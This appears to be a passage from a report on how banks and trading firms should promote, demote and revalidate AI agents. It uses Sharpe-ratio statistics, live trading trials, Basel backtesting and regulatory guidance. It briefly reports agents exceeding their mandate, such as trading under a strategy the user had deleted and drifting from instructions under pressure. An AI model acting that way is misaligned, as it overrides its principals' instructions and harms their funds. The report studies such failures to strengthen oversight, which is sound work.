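| Observed annual ratio | Years needed to show it is above 0 | Years needed to show it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.83 | – |
| 1 | 2.71 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 10.87 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
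| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The bottom row shows why some firms can judge traders by profit quickly. A market maker that earns a tiny, steady margin on thousands of trades a day may have a ratio of 5, in which case six weeks of returns are enough to judge it. An agent that picks stocks to hold for a week or a month will rarely have a ratio close to that.

Measuring returns more often doesn't shorten the wait much. A ratio of 1 requires 2.90 years of monthly returns, compared with 2.71 years when returns are measured more often. Counting trades instead of days can be misleading, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market. When Barton and colleagues treated each position as independent, their confidence intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow.

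Even these lengths are optimistic for planning a trial. An agent whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 has about a 50% chance of passing after 2.7 years, because its observed ratio is as likely to fall below 1 as above it. For an 80% chance, the trial has to last about 6.2 years. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring a test's power (its chance of detecting real skill) as one of five common errors.

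### The minimum track record length

Returns are often not normally distributed. David Bailey and López de Prado published a more general formula in 2012, which gives the minimum number of observations as

1 + [1 − *γ₃SR* + ((*γ₄* − 1)/4)*SR*²] × [*Z*/(*SR* − *B*)]².

The terms are as follows:

- ***SR*** is the observed Sharpe ratio per period. For monthly returns, this is the annual ratio divided by √12.
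- ***B*** is the benchmark ratio the agent has to beat, also per period. The closer it is to *SR*, the longer the record has to be.
- ***Z*** is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. Greater confidence requires a larger value.
- ***γ₃*** is skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Negative skewness lengthens the record if the ratio is positive.
- ***γ₄*** is kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are. It is 3 for a normal distribution, so the fraction becomes 1/2, as in the standard error above. Fatter tails lengthen the record.

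López de Prado applies the same reasoning to a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. The probability that its true ratio exceeds zero would be 98.2% if the returns were normally distributed, but their skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 reduce it to 91.3%. A third year of similar returns would raise it to 95.3%.

The formula can correct only for losses that are already in the record. An agent that sells insurance against market crashes collects small, regular premiums until a crash comes. After two quiet years, its record may show a high ratio and no negative skewness, so the agent could pass early, just before a large loss.

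The choice of benchmark deserves as much thought as the length of the track record. *Orchestration Framework for Financial Agents* (Li, Grover and colleagues, 2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.63 for a system that traded seven large US stocks in a backtest of about eight months. If those returns were roughly normal, five months would have been enough to show that the ratio was above zero. But holding the same seven stocks in equal amounts returned 47%, compared with 20% for the agents, and had a higher Sharpe ratio of 3.37. The agents limited the largest fall to 3.6%, compared with 16.2% for the equal holding, which a cautious investor might value. However, beating cash in a rising market is poor evidence that the agents could choose stocks.

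Wang separated such effects by calculating how much of each agent's return came from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth and momentum. The remainder is alpha, the part that could reflect skill. In 91 runs of six models, none had a statistically significant alpha. A single run was a weak test because its standard error was about 7 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of around 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so it is unlikely that these agents as a group had much skill.

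### The best of many agents

A firm seldom tests just one agent. Suppose it paper-trades 20 for a year, none has any skill, and their results are independent. Each observed Sharpe ratio is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 20 such draws averages about 1.9, so the winner will look excellent. After five years, the highest annualized Sharpe ratio would still average about 0.8.

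If the firm tests each agent at 95% confidence, at least one of the 20 has a 64% chance of passing. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 agents, as in the repeated looks described earlier, raises *Z* from 1.645 to 2.81. A ratio of 1 then needs almost eight years, and a ratio of 2 needs about two years.

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) instead corrects the winner's result for the number of trials and the shape of its returns. It replaces the benchmark of zero with the ratio expected from the best of that many unskilled trials. For the 20 agents after a year, this benchmark is 1.9. A winner with an observed ratio of 2.5 is only 0.6 standard errors above it, which gives about 73% confidence, rather than more than 99% against zero.

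The firm has to count every version it tried, including discarded prompts, models and risk settings. Xu and colleagues point out that FinMem, one of the systems they reviewed, selected its risk setting by the highest return in the test period. They found that none of the 18 studies corrected for the number of versions tried. If the versions are near-copies that make similar trades, the effective number of independent versions is smaller than the full count, so correcting for the full count may be too strict. But the firm can estimate the effective number only if it kept the failed versions.

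Identical agents also produce different profits by chance. Wang found that two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. Barton and colleagues saw a spread of about $3,500 between groups of agents with identical instructions. In another comparison, starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later changed a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. A firm can run two identical copies of its agent as a control. If their profits differ as much as those of the two agents it is comparing, the comparison gives it no reason to prefer the more profitable one.

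### Promoting on conduct

The early gates should therefore depend mainly on how the agent trades and whether it stays within its instructions. An agent that sends 50 orders a day sends 1,000 in four weeks. If staff find no erroneous orders among them, then by the rule of three the error rate is probably below about 0.3%. Over the same four weeks, the standard error of the agent's annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.5, so its profit is little help in telling a very good agent from a very bad one.

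| Measure | What counts against the agent | How soon it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breaches | Any attempt to exceed a limit on size, leverage or loss, even if software blocks it | From the first order |
| Erroneous orders | A wrong side or instrument, a duplicate, or a price based on old data | Weeks |
| Slippage against forecast | Fills that cost more than the agent or firm predicted | Weeks |
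| Adherence to mandate | Positions that the written strategy does not allow, or a missing stop-loss | Days |

Slippage shows why conduct is easier to measure than profit. The firm compares each fill with the market price when the agent decided to trade, which removes the large market movements that dominate profit over weeks. Suppose the costs of individual orders have a standard deviation of 0.20%. After 400 orders, or eight days, the standard error of the average is 0.01%. If an agent forecasts costs of 0.03% and pays 0.05% on average, its costs are two standard errors above its forecast. Orders on the same day can share market conditions, so a careful firm would wait a few more weeks, but it would still have an answer years before it could confirm a Sharpe ratio of 1.

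Simulated fills provide no real evidence about slippage, so the firm can apply this test only from the proposal step onwards. It can use the other three measures during paper trading as well.

Barton and colleagues found serious defects in their second fleet this way, without having to estimate skill:

- **Position size:** the median agent used leverage of 5 whether the market was calm or more than five times as volatile.
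- **Expired instructions:** one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.
- **Missing protection:** a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit orders in one 48-hour period.
- **Influence of the display:** agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose the last stock or coin shown on a list of top gainers as the one ranked just below it, which the screen left out.

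The firm can identify all of these defects without waiting for a month's profit or loss, and it can fix most of them in software. Barton and colleagues calculate that attaching a fixed exit order to each position, at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have improved results by 0.39% per position, which would have reduced the agents' losses but not made them profitable.

Language models are also capable of good conduct. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions telling it to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The average share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, and the share was lower with the rule than without it in all six pairs of runs. Wang concludes that builders should supply the trading idea themselves and use the agent to carry it out.

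A perfectly behaved agent may still have no ability to make money, in which case it will slowly lose money to trading costs. Good conduct therefore justifies only as much capital as the firm can afford to lose while it gathers evidence. Profit becomes relevant again when someone proposes a larger amount. The agent needs a loss limit throughout, but reaching that limit is weak evidence about its skill, since an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 still has a losing year about 16% of the time.

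The conduct record also needs to include a turbulent period. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) cites research in which portfolios built with language models did well in stable markets and worse in volatile ones. A backtest can help, since the firm is examining how the agent behaves, not how well it forecasts. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. They did this even though every model's training data extended past 2020. A firm that saw this pattern would want a limit on how quickly its agent can sell.

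### Live trials of AI traders

Several groups have let language models trade in live markets since 2025. In Alpha Arena, the laboratory nof1 gave six models real money to trade crypto futures. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, nof1's own account, says the lab used real money because paper trading cannot reveal all the difficulties of execution. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a foreign-exchange trial of ten models in Hong Kong. The table also includes the two fleets from Barton and colleagues, in which each user could set risk, trade size and frequency, and write a strategy in a text box.

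| Trial | Capital | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 (ForkLog) | $10,000 of real money for each of six models | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | Final balances from $4,126 to $12,231; four models lost money |
| DX Terminal Pro (Barton and colleagues) | Users' own cryptocurrency in 3,505 accounts | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 16.2% of accounts made a profit; the median account lost about half its value |
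| Agentic Trader (HKU Business School) | $100,000 for each of ten models | Six weeks from April 2026 | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |
| DXAP (Barton and colleagues) | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000, with a small real-money group | June to August 2026, continuing | Realised losses of $217,000 by 26 July; no measured group showed an edge |

HKU Business School's announcement describes the trading as live but doesn't say whether the $100,000 was real money. It names Alibaba's Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and says Moonshot's Kimi had the strongest return in another.

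The trials are far too short to rank models by skill. A single trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 8 over 16 days, or about 5 over six weeks, to show that their true ratio is above zero. Selection also inflates the winners' results, since the best of ten unskilled traders would average an annual ratio of about 4.5 after six weeks. HKU Business School says its results are only a snapshot and should not be read as a definitive measure of long-term ability.

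Press coverage can shorten the period further. nof1 started another season in November 2025 with $320,000 in total, and ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported which model was leading after the first day.

DX Terminal Pro had many more participants, but its 3,505 accounts were not independent tests, because all of them used the same model and traded the same 12 speculative tokens. Within one hour, 1,544 of them bought the same token. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent had to gain almost 5% to break even after buying and selling. The result is good evidence that these agents lost money under these conditions, but weak evidence of how the same model would perform trading shares for a bank.

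The DXAP comparison with human traders is more useful, because both groups traded either on the same exchange or against its prices. Over four days in August, agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders. Over a week, 15% of active agents made money, compared with 53% of the retail accounts. But the two groups were not perfectly matched, because most agents were paper trading and the retail sample came from a leaderboard.

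The trials can show how agents behave with money at stake, and they give firms no reason to assume that a leading model will trade profitably by default. They do not rule out profitable agents, since a firm with better data, lower costs or a proven strategy would be running a different deployment from those in the trials.

### Knight Capital and the rules on trading algorithms

Rules on automated trading also focus on conduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them, and to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that the newest US guidance on models excludes agentic AI. The market access rule still covers an agent's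 orders, because it applies to orders however the firm generates them.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen when such controls are incomplete. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on the servers that routed its orders, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which was still on that server. Knight had not used Power Peg since 2003, and had later moved the code that signalled to it that an order was complete.

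When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

Several ordinary precautions would have reduced the loss. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts. No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit,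 but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, comes closest to requiring a staged start. It covers investment firms whose algorithms determine details of orders, such as timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Before deployment, the firm has to test the algorithm, and a person designated by senior management has to authorise it. Article 8, on controlled deployment, then requires the firm to set limits in advance on:

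- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- the positions its strategy can take;
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to.

The regulation also requires firms to be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and to have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The tests check whether the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the rules and keeps working in stressed markets, but it does not have to be profitable to pass. Article 8 lets the firm set the size of the limits and does not specify what evidence justifies raising them, so a firm still needs its own criteria for doing so.

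Limits of this kind protect a firm only if they apply to the software that is running. Knight installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days, but nobody checked that each stage was complete. A firm that runs several copies of a trading agent can avoid the same mistake by comparing the model version, instructions and tools on every copy before the market opens, and blocking orders from any copy that differs.

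## Demotion, model changes and expired evidence

A bank grants an agent authority based on evidence about a specific deployment. It should demote the agent, either by returning it to an earlier stage or by narrowing its operating limits, if the agent starts to perform badly or if the deployment changes so much that the evidence no longer applies.

### Why demotion should be easier than promotion

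Suppose the alert agent closes 500 low-risk alerts a week, and the bank suspects that it now closes ten of them wrongly. Returning the alerts to analysts for two weeks would take about 200 hours of their time. If the suspicion is right, leaving the agent alone over the same period would mean 20 missed cases, which the bank counts as 2,000 wrong escalations. Each wrong escalation takes an investigator half an hour, so the missed cases are equivalent to 1,000 hours. Assuming that analysts would catch those cases, demotion is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 20% chance of being right, although the bank required 95% confidence before it promoted the agent.

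Several published schemes also make demotion easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends a minimum of three to eight work cycles before promotion, depending on the tier, but lets any team member demote the agent immediately without formal approval. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe steps from closer monitoring through reduced authority and sandboxing to a controlled shutdown, so that the firm doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and switching everything off.

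A policy of easy demotion works only if people can take back the agent's work. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, requires a periodic "unplug-the-agent" drill for its two most autonomous levels. The operator withdraws the agent and tests whether the staff on duty can take over in the time the task allows. The drill can detect a loss of staff skills, which the agent's own scores would not.

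### What should trigger demotion

In Weber and Taneja's The Digital Apprentice, an agent's skill automatically moves back a tier when the skill's correction rate exceeds a set limit, or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to satisfy the promotion formula again and receive a new human authorisation.

This rule has a weakness at the highest tier, where people intervene only in exceptional cases. The correction rate can stay low because nobody is checking the agent's work, so the bank should use the error rate from random re-reviews instead. The promotion formula also requires corrections to have fallen over time, so a burst of errors that causes a demotion makes it easier for the agent to qualify again a few windows later.

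The alert agent needs a wider set of triggers, with a response suited to each. The numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breached floor | The agent invents a transaction | Return it to shadow the same day |
| Rising error rate | It misses more test alerts with known answers | Lower its caps, then return it to advise |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Alerts arrive from a new type of account | Send those alerts to analysts |
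| Failing reviewers | Analysts catch fewer than 90% of seeded errors | Hide the agent's advice until review improves |
| Lost control | A software upgrade removes the hourly cap | Revoke its credentials until staff restore and test the cap |

Moving an agent from act to advise would do little good if analysts approved its recommendations without checking them. HAIF also demotes an agent when a team no longer has enough people to check the agent's work. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review, which may lead to demotion.

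After demoting the agent, the bank has to find out why its score fell. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes: the expert's method changed, the agent got worse, or the scoring criteria changed. If adjudicators begin to escalate alerts they used to close, the agent's measured miss rate will rise even though its behaviour is the same. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help, and the bank would have to update the instructions and rescore old cases by the new standard.

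### Basel's backtesting zones

Bank regulation already has a graded demotion rule for the models that calculate capital against trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international bank capital standards, compares each day's trading loss with the model's value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. It counts each day with a larger loss as an exception and raises a multiplier in the capital calculation if there are too many exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

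| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Chance for a sound model | Chance for a model exceeded on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model.

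The chance that a sound model produces exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days from 250. Adding this up for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of a wrongful penalty, or about one year in nine. Over five separate years, a sound model has a 43% chance of at least one penalty. These figures assume that days are independent, but large losses often come close together in a turbulent market.

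The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that any single threshold would reject sound models too often or accept bad ones too often. A model whose loss estimate is exceeded on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. With an amber zone, supervisors can respond to ambiguous results with a higher capital charge and reserve the strongest response for results that a sound model almost never produces.

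The alert bank can copy this structure. It already tests the agent on old alerts known to deserve escalation. If it tolerates a 1% miss rate, it can count misses over the latest 250 of these alerts, halve the daily cap after five misses and return the agent to the advise stage after ten.

It should not apply the same zones to errors found in random re-reviews of closed alerts. At the 0.5% rate assumed earlier, an agent that closed every low-risk alert unread would have a 99% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel rule also treats a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate the loss or the risk measure, and this is worth copying for either count. For example, a test alert on which the agent crashes should count as a miss.

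### Avoiding constant switching

An agent whose error rate is close to a threshold may cross it repeatedly by chance. Suppose an agent has a true error rate of 1%, and the bank demotes it whenever a weekly sample of 100 cases contains two or more errors. The bank would demote it after about four weeks on average. If the bank required two such weeks in a row, as HAIF does for error rates, the average would rise to 18 weeks.

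Waiting only slightly delays the response to a real fault. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the bank would demote the agent after about two weeks instead of one. Breached floors and lost controls should still cause immediate demotion, since they don't depend on sampling.

Another remedy is to set a stricter standard for regaining authority than for keeping it. Engineers call this hysteresis, and Goujon includes such a rule to keep an agent's autonomy level steady. The Basel Committee has a similar rule for individual trading desks. One of its tests compares the daily profit calculated by the risk model with the profit from the bank's own pricing. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, the desk must stop using the model to calculate its capital requirement. To return, it needs a correlation above 0.80, a pass on a second measure and 12 months of acceptable backtesting.

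### Changes that void a record

An agent can lose the evidence for its authority without ever triggering a demotion. Under the illustrative gates, the alert agent spends at least eight weeks in shadow and 13 in advise, then needs six weeks of clean re-reviews in act. This takes about half a year even if nothing goes wrong, and the model's provider may release a replacement in that time.

Hsu and colleagues list the changes that ordinarily void an Agent Reliability Profile:

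- expansion to a new operating domain, such as business customers;
- a more consequential class of action, such as writing to customers;
- removal of a critical control, such as the forced-escalation rules;
- new access or a new accountable owner;
- new connections between agents that let them delegate work in new ways;
- a change of model or harness that could alter the behaviour the firm tested.

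A Profile also has an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a firm could go further and automatically revoke the Profile every so many days unless someone revalidates it with fresh information.

Voiding the whole record after every change would discard evidence that is still valid. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The size of a change then determines what the firm has to do.

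| Size of the change | If the changed component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Keep the evidence | Keep the evidence |
| Minor | Rerun the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Keep the evidence |
| Major | Discard the evidence | Rerun the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

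For the alert agent, a major model change would invalidate the miss rate. The bank would also need to retest analysts' catch rate, because the new model may write more persuasive explanations. The test showing that revoking credentials stops the agent would still be valid, because it does not depend on the model. Evidence awaiting a retest can support the agent's existing authority until a deadline, but it cannot support expanding that authority. Srivastava presents the table as an adjustable default, without field evidence. The table doesn't cover small patches that accumulate, so the bank could, for example, treat every fifth patch as a minor change.

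The adjudicated answers are the most valuable thing the bank keeps after a model change. It does not have to decide again, for example, whether the bakery's alert deserved escalation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that task definitions, reference standards and scoring procedures can often be reused, while claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change.

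### Five ways to deal with a new model

A bank can avoid the change for a while, or collect evidence about the new version faster than it did for the old one.

| Remedy | Evidence about the new version | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old version | None | The provider may retire it |
| Replay old cases | Answers to alerts whose correct answers are known | The cases may no longer be typical |
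| Run both versions side by side | A comparison on the same live alerts | Reviewing only disagreements misses shared errors |
| Shorten the shadow stage | Fewer live cases | Less certainty about the miss rate |
| Carry over part of the old record | Indirect | Depends on how likely the new version is to be worse |

Freezing the model is the simplest remedy. A bank can do this indefinitely if it runs the model on its own computers, but if it uses a provider's service, it has to follow the provider's retirement schedule. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites retirement notices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including one for OpenAI's o3. That model left ChatGPT on 26 August 2026 while the API stayed unchanged, so a bank has to check the schedule for the specific service it uses.

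Replay is fast. The alert bank has 320 old alerts known to deserve escalation and can run a new version of the agent on all of them in a day. But the set excludes alerts that both the old agent and the analysts missed, and developers may have adjusted the agent's instructions to handle the alerts it includes. Replay is therefore more useful for rejecting a new version than for approving one.

How well replay works also depends on what was stored. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on agents that operate desktop software. The old model had chosen which parts of the screen to magnify, and the new model answered from the same images. On 71–89% of tasks, the new model's answer from these images agreed with its answer from the whole screen and was close to the old model's answer. On those tasks, replay closely matched full reruns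 overall. It fell short mainly where none of the old model's magnified images contained the target.

An alert agent could have the same problem. If the old version never opened a linked account, replaying only the records it read would hide that account from the new version too, so the bank should replay the complete snapshot. Zhang and colleagues also found that decisions based on replay alone scored at least as well as decisions based on replay plus a limited number of fresh runs. But none of the skills they tested clearly switched between helpful and harmful, so the experiment could not show whether replay would catch such a change.

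The bank can run both versions side by side, with the old one keeping its authority while the new one works in shadow. If they disagree on 1% of 2,000 weekly alerts, reviewing the 20 disagreements takes five hours a week, compared with more than 60 for the reviews in the original shadow run. Those 20 reviews show which version is better but not how good either is, so the bank still needs to review a random sample of the alerts on which they agree.

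If the bank shortened the new shadow stage to four weeks, the stage would produce 160 deserving alerts. If the new version missed none of them, the bank could put the miss rate below about 1.9%, rather than below 1%. The bank could accept this higher limit if it also halved the number of alerts the new version may close.

The best plan for the alert agent is to freeze the old version, replay old cases on its successor as soon as it is available, and then run the two side by side until the successor passes the gate. If the provider retires the old version before then, the successor should start in the stage it has reached on its own evidence.

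### How much the old record can justify

A team replacing a system may argue that the new version needs little testing because the old one was good and the new one is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much confidence in the new version that argument justifies in the worst case.

Suppose the bank is 95% sure that the old version's miss rate is at most 1%, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The two doubts, 5% and 10%, might not overlap, so the bank can be only 85% sure that the new version's miss rate is at most 1%. In the worst case, the new version has a miss rate of exactly 1% if these beliefs are right and misses everything if they are wrong. Its expected miss rate is then

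0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 100% = 15.9%.

The old record by itself therefore justifies very little. But a few tests of the new version help a great deal, because a version that missed everything would fail immediately. After ten deserving alerts without a miss, the worst remaining possibility is a 15% prior chance that the version misses about 10.5% of cases. Such a version would pass ten tests about 33% of the time, compared with 90% for a version that misses 1%. Bayes' rule then reduces the 15% chance to 6%, and the expected miss rate falls to

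0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 10.5% = 1.6%.

The table extends the calculation and adds a bank that is only 60% sure the new version is no worse.

| Deserving alerts tested, with no misses | Worst-case expected miss rate if 90% sure | If 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The bank would see 50 deserving alerts in nine days, but needs seven and a half weeks to see 300. It can therefore use the old record to restore limited authority much sooner, but not to grant more authority than the old version had, because the expected rate never falls below 1%, however many tests the new version passes. An expected rate of 1.1% is also a weaker result than the gate's 95% upper bound of 1%, because the true rate could be well above 1.1%.

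The answer depends heavily on the 90%, which the bank should estimate from experience with this task, not from the provider's benchmark scores. If nine of the bank's last ten model changes made the agent no worse, 90% is a reasonable estimate. But with only ten changes, the true figure could be as low as 61%, which would put the bank close to the right-hand column. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one. They show that this is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse.

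According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a history of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because evidence about a slightly different system is still relevant. Their calculations also show that old evidence does not always help. In an example about self-driving cars, a moderately long record in one city reduced the testing needed in another, but an extremely long record increased it, because their assumptions allowed for a car that was excellent in the first city and poor in the second.

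### Silent updates and changed conditions

These remedies work only if the bank knows when the model has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, points out that ordinary change control would miss a provider's release because the bank did not make the change. The proposal would suspend every affected agent until the agent passed validation again, with no exceptions for agents in its top two tiers. That is sensible for an agent that closes alerts, provided analysts can take the work back that day.

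To detect an unannounced update, the bank can run the agent on the same 100 old alerts every night. If an update changes the answers to 3% of alerts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 answers will change. Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so the bank first has to measure how many answers change on a night without an update.

A frozen model can still behave differently over time. Goujon describes agents that gradually depart from their instructions under sustained pressure from their surroundings, without any change to the model's parameters. *A-CPES* calls for revalidating an agent whenever its memory or tools change.

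The cases can change too. Suppose the alert agent misses 2% of structuring cases and 8% of cases involving rapid movement of funds. If structuring makes up 80% of deserving alerts, the overall miss rate is 3.2%. If launderers change their methods and the split becomes even, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. Tracking each type separately lets the bank see the cause and return only the rapid-movement cases to analysts.

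A trading firm can reduce its agent's position limits as soon as volatility leaves the range in the agent's record, without waiting for errors. A-CPES calls for promotion to be based on evidence from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours.

### Faults shared across a platform

Banks increasingly build many agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues report that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have such platforms, and that Stripe's platform connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. A compromised tool or an overly broad credential template would affect every agent that used it, but might not appear in any individual agent's Profile.

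Forty agents with 300 clean cases each do not provide 12,000 independent tests of the platform they share. If they all use the same credential template and none has ever tried a forbidden action, their records contain no evidence that the template would block one.

Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a limit on what any agent built on the platform can do. Testers try to exceed this limit, and one success disproves the claimed limit for every agent and voids all the Profiles that rely on it. The platform also needs a record of which components each agent uses, so that a smaller change, such as a fault in one tool, voids only the Profiles that depend on that tool.

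A shared fault can also overwhelm the people who have to take over. If each of the 40 agents saves 100 hours of work a week, demoting them all would give staff an extra 4,000 hours of work a week, enough for 100 full-time employees. The bank should update a few agents at a time and keep the others on the old version until the first group has run without problems. It also has to decide in advance which work can wait, because it will not have 100 trained people available.

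## What supervisors ask for and what firms have disclosed

There is plenty of official advice on governing AI, but supervisors do not appear to have set a number of cases or an error rate that would justify letting a bank's agent act alone. The main US guidance on bank models leaves out AI agents, and the main international guidance is voluntary.

### US guidance on models

From 2011, US banks managed model risk under a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. In a footnote, they exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call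 "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide how it controls any tool the guidance does not cover.

This guidance covers only part of the alert agent's workflow. If a statistical model scores transactions and raises the alerts, the guidance covers that model. It does not cover the agent that reads the alerts. It also does not cover the fixed rule that picks out low-risk alerts, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could therefore follow the guidance in full without examining two of the three components that decide whether an alert closes.

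Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes agents, but this does not excuse a bank that runs one badly, because the bank's duty to detect and report suspicious activity comes from other rules.

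Parts of the guidance are still useful for agents. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need forces a bank to start sooner, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They also recommend further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. This is similar to requiring another shadow stage when the alert agent takes on a new type of case.

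The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the new guidance, that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request only gathers comments, so it would not fill the gap by itself, but its questions would show banks which issues concern the agencies most.

Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for banks and regulators to discuss agents in common terms. They warn that if an agent causes serious harm at a regulated firm before a shared framework exists, regulators may respond with crude restrictions that also block useful agents. But the agencies had good reason not to just extend the old approach. It suits systems that produce numerical estimates, whereas an agent can also act on its estimates and may, for example, send a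 sound one to the wrong customer.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covered agents directly in its consultation draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final report's 12 practices: four on governing the whole organisation and eight on managing AI through its lifecycle. The practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden, commenting on the draft in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected them to influence supervisors.

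The draft describes staged deployment only briefly. The FSB lists staged approvals among the safeguards a firm may use, with supervised experiments in a controlled environment followed by pilot phases before deployment. It observes that firms often begin with non-critical work and move to critical work "as they gain comfort with use". Comfort is a much weaker condition than a gate, because a manager can become comfortable with the alert agent after a quiet month in which nobody checked its closures.

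The FSB is stricter about performance. It prefers firms to set thresholds before they see results, although it accepts that this may be harder for agents, and it suggests no figures in its section on performance. It also says that firms can use a system's track record to see where they need to look more closely, which is a narrower use than deciding how much authority to grant.

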